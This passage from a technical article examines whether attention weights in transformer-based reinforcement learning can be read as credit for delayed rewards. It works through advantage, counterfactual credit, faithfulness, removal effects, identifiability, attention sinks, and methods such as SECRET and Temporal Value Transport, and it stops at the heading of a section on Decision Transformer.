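# Attention weights as credit and as explanation in reinforcement learning

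## Credit, relevance and attention

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from numerical rewards that follow its actions. These rewards often come late. The result of a chess game is known only after the last move, and a language model that writes a long solution to a mathematics problem may get a single reward for the final answer. The training method therefore needs some estimate of which earlier actions contributed to the reward.

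Many neural networks now used in reinforcement learning contain a component called attention. At each step, it computes a set of shares, called attention weights, that determine how much information the network takes in from each earlier step. Some researchers interpret these weights as estimates of credit, so that a step with a large weight counts as having earned the reward. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Decision Transformer* that attention allows a network layer to assign "credit" by linking states to returns. Whether that interpretation is sound depends on what credit means and on what the weights do inside the network.

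### Delayed reward and credit

An episode is one run of a task from start to finish. At each step t the agent observes a state sₜ, chooses an action aₜ and receives a reward rₜ, which may be zero. Its policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. When the only reward comes at the end, the agent has to work out how much each decision influenced an outcome that came long after it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) calls this the temporal credit assignment problem and traces it to Marvin Minsky, who raised it in 1961.

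The crudest way to assign credit is to credit every action. REINFORCE, a basic training algorithm, adjusts the probability of each action according to the return that followed it. Schubert (2022) points out in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* that a useless action that happens to precede a success therefore gets as much credit as the action that caused it. With unlimited data these errors average out, because useful actions are followed by higher returns on average, but the agent may need a great many episodes. Most algorithms also discount later rewards, which amounts to assuming that recent actions matter more, and this assumption fails when the reward comes late.

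Finer methods rest on a few standard quantities. The return is the total reward from step t onwards,

Zₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

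A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

V(s) is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action, so the advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

An agent starts in a room with a key, which it can take or leave. It then crosses an empty room to a door that gives a reward of 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it does not. If there is no discounting and the agent always reaches the door, Q(take) = 1 and Q(leave) = 0. Under a policy that takes the key with probability p, the starting state has value p, so taking the key has advantage 1 − p. This advantage is 0.5 for a policy that takes the key half the time and 0.01 for one that takes it 99% of the time, yet under both policies taking the key raises the reward from 0 to 1.

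An action's measured effect depends on what the action is compared with. *Causal policy ranking* (2021) compares an action with an alternative drawn at random. For two equally likely actions, this gives an effect of 0.5 regardless of the policy.

| Comparison for taking the key | Policy takes it 50% of the time | Policy takes it 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own average (the advantage) | 0.5 | 0.01 |
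| An action picked at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leaving the key | 1 | 1 |

The 0.01 is a sensible training signal, because an agent that nearly always takes the key has almost nothing left to learn about taking it. But it would be a badly misleading explanation of why the agent was rewarded at the door. All the figures also depend on what the agent does later. Pignatelli and colleagues remark that picking up a key means little if the policy does not go on to open the door. If the agent in the example reached the door in only half its episodes, every number in the table would halve.

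The field has no agreed formal definition of credit. Pignatelli and colleagues found broad agreement on an informal notion of credit but many different formulas for it, and they decline to name one as correct. They also describe a trade-off between action values and causal influence. Action values are easy to learn because they reflect how actions and returns correlate in experience. Causal influence is more reliable when conditions change, but it is much harder to learn from recorded experience alone.

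Several researchers want credit to reflect an action's effect in one particular episode. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as reasoning about what would have happened under different actions with everything else the same, and Meulemans, Schug and colleagues pose it as a question in their title, *Would I have gotten that reward?* The advantage doesn't measure this because it averages over episodes. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, give an example in which the first action leads either to a branch where the last action decides the reward or to a branch where a coin flip does. If the policy acts at random, the average reward is 0.5 in both branches, so the first action has zero advantage either way. They argue that the first action deserves more credit in an episode that succeeded by skill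 than in one that succeeded by luck.

Their own measure replaces sets of the agent's actions with choices from a baseline policy, simulates what follows, and averages each action's contribution over all possible sets, so it too needs a stated comparison. They applied it to DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, and scored the same 13-step solution against two baselines. Against random behaviour, credit was spread almost evenly, because every step had to be right, and tapered off after the door opened. Against a baseline that walks the shortest path to the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door got roughly zero credit, because the baseline would have taken them anyway. Picking up the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the baseline could not reproduce shared the credit equally.

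Credit is how much an action changed the reward that followed, compared with a stated alternative. "Changed" is meant causally, so a correlation between the action and the reward is not enough. In the definition Schubert uses, one variable has a causal effect on another if intervening to set the first to different values changes the distribution of the second.

### Text as a sequence of actions

Language models fit the same scheme, and *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to map them onto it. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. An action is the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the environment only appends it to the state. The reward is undiscounted and stays at zero until the model stops, when the whole response receives one score, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

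When responses are scored 0 or 1, the value of an unfinished response is the probability that the model will go on to answer correctly. The advantage of a token is the change in that probability, V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), with the actual score replacing V(sₜ₊₁) at the last token. The advantages in a response add up to its score minus the starting value, so if a model solves a problem 40% of the time, the advantages in a correct solution add up to 0.6.

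Because the state is only text, a researcher can go back to any point in a response. Kazemnejad and colleagues had the model complete partial solutions several times and averaged the scores to estimate the value at each point. On a subset of MATH, a set of competition problems, most reasoning steps had little or no advantage over the step before. In one solution they illustrate, the model always finished correctly after a single critical step. Several popular training methods nonetheless give every token in a response equal credit, which is one reason it would be useful to have a signal that identifies the important steps with little compute.

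The translation is less exact when a model uses tools or browses the web. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, treats the model's whole reply at each turn as the action in such tasks, which run from ten turns to more than a hundred. The model sees only part of the state, and feeding it the old text does not restore a web page or database to its earlier state.

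### How an attention head works

The transformer, the type of network behind current language models, turns each item of its input into a vector, or list of numbers. In a language model, the items are tokens. In Decision Transformer, which predicts an agent's actions from recorded episodes, each time step supplies three items: the reward still to come, the state and the action.

An attention head is a unit that moves information between positions in this sequence. It first applies three learned linear maps to the vector at each position, which yield a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. (The key vector has nothing to do with the key to the door, nor the value vector with the value of a state.) To update position i, the head takes the dot product of its query vector with the key vector at each position j, which gives one score per position. It then applies the softmax function,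 which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ).

The results αᵢⱼ are the attention weights. None is negative, and for each i they sum to one. Finally the head adds up the value vectors in those shares,

zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ,

and passes zᵢ on. Many implementations also scale the scores down before the softmax, which changes nothing in the outline.

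An attention weight is a share of what one head takes in at one position, so its size depends on what else is in the sequence. With three positions and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the softmax weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. With 98 zeros instead of two, the weight for the score of 2 drops to about 0.07.

Models that predict the next item use a causal mask, which restricts the sums for position i to that position and earlier ones. ("Causal" here refers to order in time, not to cause and effect.) A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own three maps, and combines their outputs, so a position can have a large weight in one head and almost none in another. Models also stack layers, and a network with 12 layers of 12 heads computes 727,200 weights for a sequence of 100 positions. Anyone who wants a single number per step has to choose among these weights or average them.

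When attention layers are stacked, the vector at each position from the second layer on already contains information that earlier heads brought in from other positions. A weight on position j therefore applies to this mixture, which may have little to do with the original item there. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, make the same point about recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence word by word. In these networks, the vector for each word depends on the whole sentence, so an attention weight applies to the word in its context.

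Chen and colleagues illustrated attention as credit using a task called Key-to-Door, which is much like the example above. They overlaid the attention weights from all time steps of one successful episode, and the weights were concentrated near the steps where the agent picked up the key and reached the door.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The picture is persuasive, which is a reason to treat it with care. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can be either one without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to decide whether a defendant is likely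 to reoffend.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's prediction. It highlights random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights have no connection to what the model did. They conclude that neither human opinions of an explanation nor human-made answer keys can test faithfulness. Someone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also treat the supposed built-in transparency of attention as a claim to verify, and they ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no.

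Tutek and Šnajder use "faithful" differently. They imagine an oracle that sorts the words of a text into relevant and irrelevant ones as a human reader would, and they call attention faithful if most of its weight falls on the relevant words. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this is a test of plausibility, because a classifier's output may well depend on words that no reader would pick. The Key-to-Door picture convinces viewers because they already know what the key does, so it has the same weakness as evidence about the model.

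A faithful explanation has to track relevance, which is how much the model's output depends on a given part of its input. A common test is erasure, in which the researcher deletes the parts that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes.

### From weight to relevance, and from relevance to credit

Reading attention weights as credit takes two inferences. The first, from weight to relevance, is that the model relied on the steps with large weights. The second, from relevance to credit, is that those steps brought about the reward. The long dispute over whether attention explains the decisions of text classifiers bears only on the first inference, since a text classifier does not act in an environment that gives rewards.

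In the key-and-door example, attention weight can fail to track relevance even when relevance matches credit. Suppose a two-layer network predicts the reward from a record of the episode by checking whether the agent picked up the key. Deleting the pickup from its input lowers the predicted reward from 1 to 0. In the first layer, a head copies into the position where the agent enters the empty room the information that the agent has the key. In the second layer, the final position puts nearly all its weight on that position. The model relied on the pickup, and the pickup did cause the reward, but anyone reading the second layer's weights would credit entering the empty room.

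Even faithful attention weights can credit the wrong step. Suppose that in the recorded episodes, every agent that took the key had first stepped on a blue tile beside it, and no other agent stepped on the tile. A network can then predict the reward perfectly from the tile alone. Its attention weight falls on the tile step, and deleting that step from the input changes the prediction, so the weight correctly shows what the model used. But an agent that steps on the tile and leaves the key gets no reward at the door. More episodes of the same kind would not expose the mistake, because every agent in them does both or neither. A training method that rewarded the agent according to these weights would therefore reward it for stepping on tiles.

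The two errors can also cancel out. A network might rely on the tile while its largest attention weight happens to be on the pickup, and the attention map would then look right. A match between one map and the known cause is therefore weak evidence for either link.

A researcher can test the link from weight to relevance by altering the model's input or internal computation and observing the prediction, but testing the link from relevance to credit requires changing the action in the environment and observing the reward. According to Zhang, if both actions are run from the same restored state, including any hidden part of it, and under the same later policy and scoring, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of credit for that comparison.

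It may be impossible to tell from records alone whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a small construction, adapted here to use keys. An agent takes a brass key when a hidden coin lands heads and a steel key when it lands tails, and the door opens every time. One possibility is that the brass key always works and the steel key works only after tails, so choosing brass over steel raises the expected reward by one half. Another is that the steel key always works and the brass key works only after heads, so the same choice lowers the expected reward by one half. Both possibilities produce identical records, so no method that uses only the history, the action and the reward can distinguish them, however it weights the steps.

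## What the mathematics lets an attention weight mean

An attention head multiplies each step's weight by a value vector, so the weight alone doesn't determine how much the step adds to the head's output. Small examples with numbers in place of vectors show how much a step's weight and its contribution can differ, and when they agree.

### One head, three steps

Suppose a head reads three steps of an episode, and each value vector is a single number. The head's output is z = Σ αᵢvᵢ. With weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and values of 0.1, 2.0 and −4.0, this comes to

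z = 0.07 + 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.37.

Each of the three steps contributes αᵢvᵢ to the sum. The first step has 70% of the weight but the smallest contribution. The third has 5% of the weight, but its contribution is almost three times as large as the first step's and in the opposite direction.

A researcher could also measure relevance by deleting a step and letting the softmax share out the weight among the steps that remain. Each remaining weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − αᵢ), so the new output is (z − αᵢvᵢ)/(1 − αᵢ). The removal effect is the old output minus the new one:

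z − (z − αᵢvᵢ)/(1 − αᵢ) = αᵢ(vᵢ − z)/(1 − αᵢ).

For the first step this gives 0.70 × (0.1 − 0.37)/0.30 = −0.63, because deleting that step raises the output from 0.37 to 1.00.

| Step | Weight | Value | Additive contribution | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | −0.63 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −4.0 | −0.20 | −0.23 |

The first step now matters most. It also holds the output down, although its additive contribution is slightly positive.

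The two measures disagree because they compare the step's value with different baselines. The removal effect equals αᵢ(vᵢ − z₋ᵢ), where z₋ᵢ is the output without step i, while the additive contribution is αᵢ(vᵢ − 0). The first step's value of 0.1 is close to zero but far below 1.00, the output the head would have produced from the other two steps. Both baselines are reasonable but, as with credit, the number means little unless one states which baseline was used.

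Zero is a somewhat arbitrary alternative, though. If we add 4 to every value and the next layer subtracts 4 from the head's output, the network computes exactly what it did before, because the weights sum to one. The removal effects also stay the same, but the additive contributions become 2.87, 1.50 and 0, which puts them in the same order as the weights. Removal effects have a different drawback. They don't add up to the output, and here they total −0.32.

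Engineers have derived the same removal formula while trying to reduce the memory that language models use. A model that writes long texts stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens, and some methods discard the tokens that matter least. *DropKV* (2026) gives the formula with the opposite sign, as the new output minus the old. *PeekKV* (2026) shows that it is exact whenever the weight is below one, which is always true for earlier tokens because the current token also gets some weight. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) concludes that a token is important only if it gets a non-negligible weight and its value vector differs from the head's current output. In an example in *CAOTE* (2025), taking the value vectors into account changes which token is discarded.

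With real value vectors, the formulas hold for each coordinate. The effect on the prediction also depends on which directions the later layers use, so a long value vector has no effect if it points in a direction they don't use.

### Weights have no sign

Credit can be negative. An agent that throws away the key before it reaches the door has lowered its reward, and a sound estimate would give that step negative credit. Softmax weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish a step that raised a prediction from one that lowered it. The third step in the example has 5% of the attention whether its value raises or lowers the prediction.

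Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested how much this matters in practice. For each input, they removed or masked the part with the largest explanation score and checked the model's confidence in its original prediction. If the score was positive and the confidence rose, they counted a violation. They tested nine explanation methods across six tasks. Methods that cannot give negative scores, including raw attention weights, did worst, and multiplying the weights by gradients improved the results considerably.

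One of their models answered questions about pictures. In many cases, deleting the 10% of image regions with the most attention made the model more confident in its answer. This happened even when the weights tracked the size of each region's effect well, so the weights would have passed a test that measures only size.

### Layers, bypasses and other heads

The formulas above describe one head at one position, with all the other vectors held fixed. In a deep network, earlier layers have already mixed those vectors. Brunner, Liu and colleagues measured this mixing in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), using BERT, a 12-layer language model in which every token can attend to every other. They used gradients to estimate how strongly the vector at each position responds to small changes in each input token. The token originally at a position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total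 response after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

A position can still keep a recognisable identity when most of what it carries comes from other positions. In the last two layers, a position's own token was the largest single contributor about 70% of the time, and a simple linear map recovered 93% of the original tokens from the final vectors.

A more recent experiment shows how mixing affects the reading of an attention map. Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, gave an open language model lists of 29 numbers and had it predict the thirtieth. The numbers never repeat, but partway through each list the differences between neighbouring numbers start to repeat. One list ends in 450, and the correct next number is 442, because at the matching point earlier in the list the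 numbers went from 417 to 409.

The model stored the difference between 417 and 409, −8, at the position of 409. The researchers tested this by copying internal vectors from that position, and query vectors from the final position, into a run on a list of only 100s. The model then gave a higher probability to 100 plus the stored difference. So a head that puts a large weight on 409 retrieves a quantity that depends equally on 417, but a reader of the attention map would see only 409.

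Information can also bypass attention. Each layer has a residual connection, which adds the output of its heads to the vector already at the position. Suppose that vector contributes 5 to a prediction and the head in the example adds its 0.37. The weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 then describe how the model computed about 7% of the total. A reward predictor might predict the reward solely from an open door in the final observation, using information carried by the residual connection. Its heads would still give the earlier steps weights that sum to one.

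Heads can also cancel each other. If two heads each give a step a weight of 0.9, but the step's value is 1 in one head and −1 in the other, its average attention is 0.9 and its net contribution is zero.

Redundant heads also make it harder to interpret experiments that remove heads. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, while removing both may change a lot. Later parts of the network may also compensate for a missing head. They also describe earlier work by Michel and colleagues, in which the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily those that mattered most for performance.

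### Different weights, same output

Suppose the record of an episode shows at every step whether the agent is holding the key. The steps after the pickup carry the same evidence. If their value vectors are equal, a head gets the same output by putting a weight of 0.8 on one of these steps, 0.4 on each of two, or 0.1 on each of eight. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) gives a similar example from text classification, in which a film review may contain several favourable passages, any one of which would be enough for the classifier.

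Different weights can give the same output even when the value vectors differ. In the three-step example, weights of 0.10, 0.66 and 0.24 also give 0.37 (0.01 + 1.32 − 0.96). The first step's weight could be anywhere from just above 0 to almost 0.86, with the other two adjusted to keep the output at 0.37.

Brunner and colleagues proved that this freedom is normal for long inputs. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. Let n be the number of positions and d the length of the value vectors, and change each weight by some amount δᵢ. The output stays the same if Σδᵢvᵢ = 0, which amounts to d equations, one for each coordinate. The weights still sum to one if Σδᵢ = 0, which is one more equation. With n unknowns, there are solutions other than zero whenever

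n > d + 1,

and they form a space of at least n − d − 1 dimensions. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough change in any of these directions keeps them positive. The exception is a head with practically all its weight on one position, where there may be no room to move.

In the three-step example, n is 3 and d is 1. BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers, so the result applies to inputs of 66 tokens or more. Larger models commonly use 128 numbers, which raises the minimum to 130 tokens. Long episodes and written solutions to mathematics problems easily exceed that.

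Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof ignores how a head computes its weights. The alternative weights must also be ones that the head could compute from queries and keys, and short key vectors can't produce every pattern. Suppose the queries and keys in the three-step example are single numbers too. The head can only give weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 if the second key lies between the other two. No query can then give the second step the highest score, so the head can't produce the alternative weights of 0.10, 0.66 and 0.24 unless the keys change.

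Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof suggested, but still not always unique. They propose shorter key vectors or longer value vectors, and report that such models performed about as well on ten text classification datasets.

Naim and Asher respond differently, by choosing one standard set of weights among all those that give the same output. They remove the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and keep the total at one. For the three-step example, this gives roughly 0.37, 0.47 and 0.15. Their proof that the new weights are never negative is mistaken. With values of 0, 1 and 3 and weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, their method gives the third position a weight of −0.07.

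For any given input, a trained head computes and uses one set of weights, even if those weights are not identifiable from its output. Non-identifiability does mean that nobody can infer from the output that a particular weight had to be large. The result can also expose large weights that have no effect on the output. When Brunner and colleagues used an earlier version of the same idea to remove the ineffective part of BERT's attention, a peak on the marker that separates sentences disappeared from the middle layers.

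### Attention sinks

Softmax weights sum to one even when no position holds anything useful. When that happens, trained heads often put most of their weight on a position that adds little, usually the first. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such positions "attention sinks" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted language models to process endless text while keeping only the most recent tokens in memory, and found that the models broke down once the first few tokens dropped out.

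Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. On a long book, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

The first step in the three-step example also has a large weight, a small contribution and a large removal effect. Removing a sink shifts its weight to the other positions, which makes their contributions much larger.

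Sinks can take up a large share of a model's attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model, in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads whose average weight on the first token was at least 0.8. Such heads made up 46% of all heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version.

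The causal mask helps explain why surplus attention weight goes to the first position. Xiao and colleagues noted that all later tokens can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that the first token can attend only to itself, so later tokens never change its vector, which makes it a stable place to put the surplus.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful. Repeated rounds of attention tend to make the vectors at different positions more alike, and a sink slows this down by letting a head do almost nothing. They examined one head in Gemma 7B, a Google model, that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. The start marker had the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest, so by default the head barely changes anything. In another test, when they changed a single word in a prompt,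 such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the network if they had removed the start marker.

Softmax attention needs a sink to perform some tasks. Ran-Milo (2026) proved this in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* for a task in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If a single-layer model spreads noticeable weight over ordinary tokens when there is no trigger, it can output zero only by shrinking those tokens' values to almost nothing, which leaves nothing to average when the trigger comes. Nearly all the weight must therefore go to the start marker at every position without a trigger.

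For deeper models, the proof guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer and at one position. Ran-Milo also showed that the task needs no sink if the head replaces softmax with a function that doesn't force the weights to sum to one.

The theorem concerns one artificial task, and language models in general can do well without sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained 7-billion-parameter models with a gate that scales each head's output according to the current input. The sinks vanished with almost no increase in perplexity, presumably because the gate can switch a head off, so the head no longer needs a place to put unused weight.

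They also found that the share of sinks rose from 4% to 46% as the vectors in each head grew from 8 to 128 numbers. In existing models, position mattered far more than content. When placed first in a text, over 98% of the vocabulary developed the extreme internal values that usually accompany a sink, but rarely did so anywhere else.

Researchers still disagree about whether sinks are empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that read both images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. Under a causal mask, the first token can't hold information about the tokens that follow it. But some image patches in these models also become sinks, and a sink later in the sequence can hold information about the tokens before it.

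In a reward predictor with a causal mask, the first position is the first step of the episode, so a sink there would look like strong credit for that step. Leaving the first position out of the map would only partly help, because in language models full stops and line breaks can also become sinks.

### When a weight equals a contribution

An attention weight can equal a step's contribution to a prediction only under demanding conditions. The prediction must depend linearly on the output of one head, and nothing relevant can reach it through other heads or the residual connection. Each vector the head reads must describe a single step, which in practice means that no earlier layer has mixed information across steps. Even then, whether the weight equals the contribution depends on the value vectors.

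The additive contributions αᵢvᵢ are proportional to the weights for every step only if all the values vᵢ equal the same number c. Since the weights sum to one, the prediction is then c whatever the weights are. Anyone who divides a predicted return among the steps in proportion to their attention weights is therefore treating the values as equal.

Removal effects fit even less well. If they were all the same multiple c of the weights, the removal formula would give vᵢ − z = c(1 − αᵢ) for every step. Multiplying both sides by αᵢ and adding up over the steps gives

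0 = c Σ αᵢ(1 − αᵢ).

With two or more steps, every softmax weight lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the sum is positive and c must be zero. Removal effects can therefore be proportional to the weights across a whole head only if every removal effect is zero.

A more useful case is a head that detects one thing. If one step has a value of 1 and all the others have a value of 0, the head's output equals the weight on that step, as do the step's additive contribution and removal effect. A one-layer reward predictor would meet this condition if its value were 1 for picking up the key and 0 for everything else. The weights on the other steps would still not indicate their contributions, which are zero however much attention those steps get.

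Researchers often need only a ranking of steps, which is a weaker requirement when contributions are additive. If all the values are positive and the largest is at most twice the smallest, any step with more than twice the weight of another also contributes more. Checking this requires the value vectors as well as the weights, but anyone who can extract the weights can usually extract the value vectors too.

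## Reward predictors tested where the true cause is known

The designer of a simulated task decides what causes the reward, so researchers can compare attention weights with the true cause. *Self-Attentional Credit Assignment for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, Marinier and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison with a method called SECRET, which trains a small transformer to predict rewards from records of an agent's behaviour and uses its attention weights as credit.

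### SECRET

The predictor takes in an episode as a sequence of observation-action pairs, one per step. At each step, it predicts whether the reward is positive, negative or zero, using only that step and earlier ones. It has a single attention layer with a single head, so each vector the head reads describes only one step, each prediction has one set of weights to interpret, and no other head can cancel the head's output. The weights still need not match the steps' contributions, because the value vectors can differ.

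Ferret and colleagues had the model predict the sign of the reward because models trained on the exact amount tended to settle on poor solutions. Since most steps bring no reward, they also made each rewarded step count about 250 times as much in training as an unrewarded one. They justify using the attention weights as credit by arguing that the model attends to past steps that reduce its uncertainty about the reward, so those steps should be the ones that explain it. When the model correctly predicts a nonzero reward, SECRET divides that reward among the steps in proportion to their attention weights.

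The argument fails if the model can predict the reward without using earlier steps. A full picture of a grid shows which switches the agent has already pressed, so the current step is enough to predict the reward. A predictor given that picture could be perfectly accurate, with perfectly faithful weights, and still assign all the credit to the last step. Ferret and colleagues therefore cropped the picture to a small window around the agent, which forced the model to recover the missing information from earlier steps.

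One test of the attention weights used a grid world called Triggers, where the agent moves one square at a time and activates switches by stepping on them. Collecting a prize gives a reward of 1 if the agent has activated every switch and −1 otherwise, and nothing else gives a reward. The training data were 40,000 episodes in which the agent moved at random and saw 3×3 squares at a time.

Ferret and colleagues tested the model on mazes it had not seen, treating the steps at which the agent moved onto a switch as the correct ones to credit. They counted a step as credited if its weight was above 0.2. On average, 96% of the credited steps were switch activations (precision), and the method found 94% of the activations (recall).

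This is much better evidence than a single attention map, because it covers many episodes and the rules of the game determine the correct answer. It also helped that the agents moved randomly. They reached switches at varied times and often missed some, so few other events consistently coincided with pressing a switch.

The setting also made the problem easier. Just before an activation, the model's input shows a switch next to the agent and a move towards it, so the same pair contains both the cause of the later reward and the best evidence of that cause. Afterwards the switch disappears, and the small window shows little trace of it. The test therefore doesn't show whether attention finds causes or only evidence of them.

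The scoring also hides some errors. Weights of 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22 on three switches would get a perfect score, although the agent needed all three equally. And since the weights sum to one, at most four steps can exceed 0.2. That is enough for a maze with three switches, but if a maze had six and the model attended to them equally, each would get about 0.17 and recall would be zero.

Which actions count as the true cause also depends on what they are compared with. The test's labels give no credit to the moves that brought the agent to a switch, although the agent could not have pressed the switch without them. When Li and colleagues measured credit relative to random behaviour in DoorKey, such moves got about as much credit as picking up the key.

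Another limit is that attention can only be assigned to steps that happened. When the agent collects a prize too early, it loses a point because it did not press a switch, and no step in the record corresponds to that omission.

### Keys, larger mazes and reversed controls

Ferret and colleagues also tried SECRET on a keys-and-doors puzzle in DMLab, a set of first-person 3D games. The colour of a key shows which door it opens. The agent can hold only one key, so taking the wrong one cuts it off from later rewards. The game normally gives a point for each key, but they removed these points so that any credit for keys had to come from the doors. They trained the predictor on 10,000 episodes from an agent that could already play, because random play rarely earned high rewards.

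The attention weights clustered around the moments when the agent picked up a key. Ferret and colleagues show this only in a plot and report no precision or recall, and they say the weights were often off by one step. The agent could pick up a key while moving backwards, without seeing it, which made the pickup harder to detect.

They mainly wanted to reuse the credit in new environments. They used the weights to give agents extra rewards on the way to a prize, in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. Agents with these rewards learned visibly faster in new Triggers mazes and in DMLab. The predictor also helped when they moved it from 8×8 to 12×12 grids and when they reversed the controls so that "up" moved the agent down. With reversed controls, starting from a network trained under the normal controls could slow learning, while the extra rewards only helped.

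The result with reversed controls is surprising if the weights pick out actions. When a switch is above the agent, the action "up" moves the agent onto the switch under normal controls but away from it under reversed controls. The predictor may have relied mainly on seeing a switch beside the agent and much less on the direction of the move. The method also assigned credit only for rewards that the predictor had predicted correctly, which would have limited the harm from misread moves.

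### Sending value back through memory

A reward predictor can also be part of the agent. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that stores a vector for every step in an external memory. The agent reads from the memory through attention, which gives every past step a read weight. It uses what it reads to choose actions and predict the reward still to come.

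Their algorithm, Temporal Value Transport, uses the read weights to decide where to send later value. The agent also computes a read strength, which makes the weights more or less concentrated. When this strength rises above a threshold, the algorithm picks the moment t′ at which it peaks. It then adds an artificial reward to each earlier step t:

α · w(t) · V̂.

Here w(t) is the read weight on step t, V̂ is the agent's prediction of future reward just after the read, and α is a discount. Suppose an agent at a door predicts 10 points and puts a read weight of 0.3 on the step where it picked up the key. With α = 0.9, that step gets an extra reward of 2.7.

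Recent steps get nothing extra because ordinary learning already covers them. The cut-off is 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 25 steps when the discount factor γ is 0.96.

Hung and colleagues tested the algorithm on tasks with three phases. The agent does something useful in the first phase, collects apples in the second, and can earn the delayed reward in the third. The apples give rewards unrelated to the first phase, and their number varies from episode to episode. This variation can hide the effect of anything the agent did earlier.

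In the Active Visual Match task, the agent first has to find a coloured square in a two-room maze. It then spends 30 seconds collecting apples worth five points each, and finally has to choose the matching colour from four squares. Only the agent with Temporal Value Transport learned to look for the square. An agent with the same memory but no value transport wandered during the first phase and did only slightly better than chance at the final choice. When the apples were worth nothing, memory agents with little discounting could learn the task without value transport.

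Key-to-Door has the same structure, with a key in the first phase and a locked door in the third. In the last room, the agent should go to the door whether or not it has the key, so it needs memory to predict its reward but not to act well. The agent learned to read memories of the first phase when it stood at the door, and the transported value trained it to fetch the key. The other agents did not learn to fetch it reliably.

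The comparison agent had the same memory, so the improvement must have come from the value transport. The read weights evidently sent value to roughly the right part of the episode. They did not have to be exact, because ordinary learning can pass a reward back to the pickup from a step shortly after it.

The transported reward also does not measure credit. In another task, the agent loses 1 point in the last phase if it took a red key, 10 if it took a blue key and 20 if it took neither. Taking the red key is therefore worth 19 points compared with taking no key, but the value sent back to that step is negative. The agent still learned the task because the other choices brought larger penalties in other episodes. The read weights identified the step where the choice was made, and the differences between episodes showed which choice was best.

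Strong memory reads can also occur in tasks without long delays, where sending value back may reinforce irrelevant actions. Hung and colleagues found that value transport usually made little difference on a set of ordinary tasks, but slightly reduced performance on one.

### The Decision Transformer test

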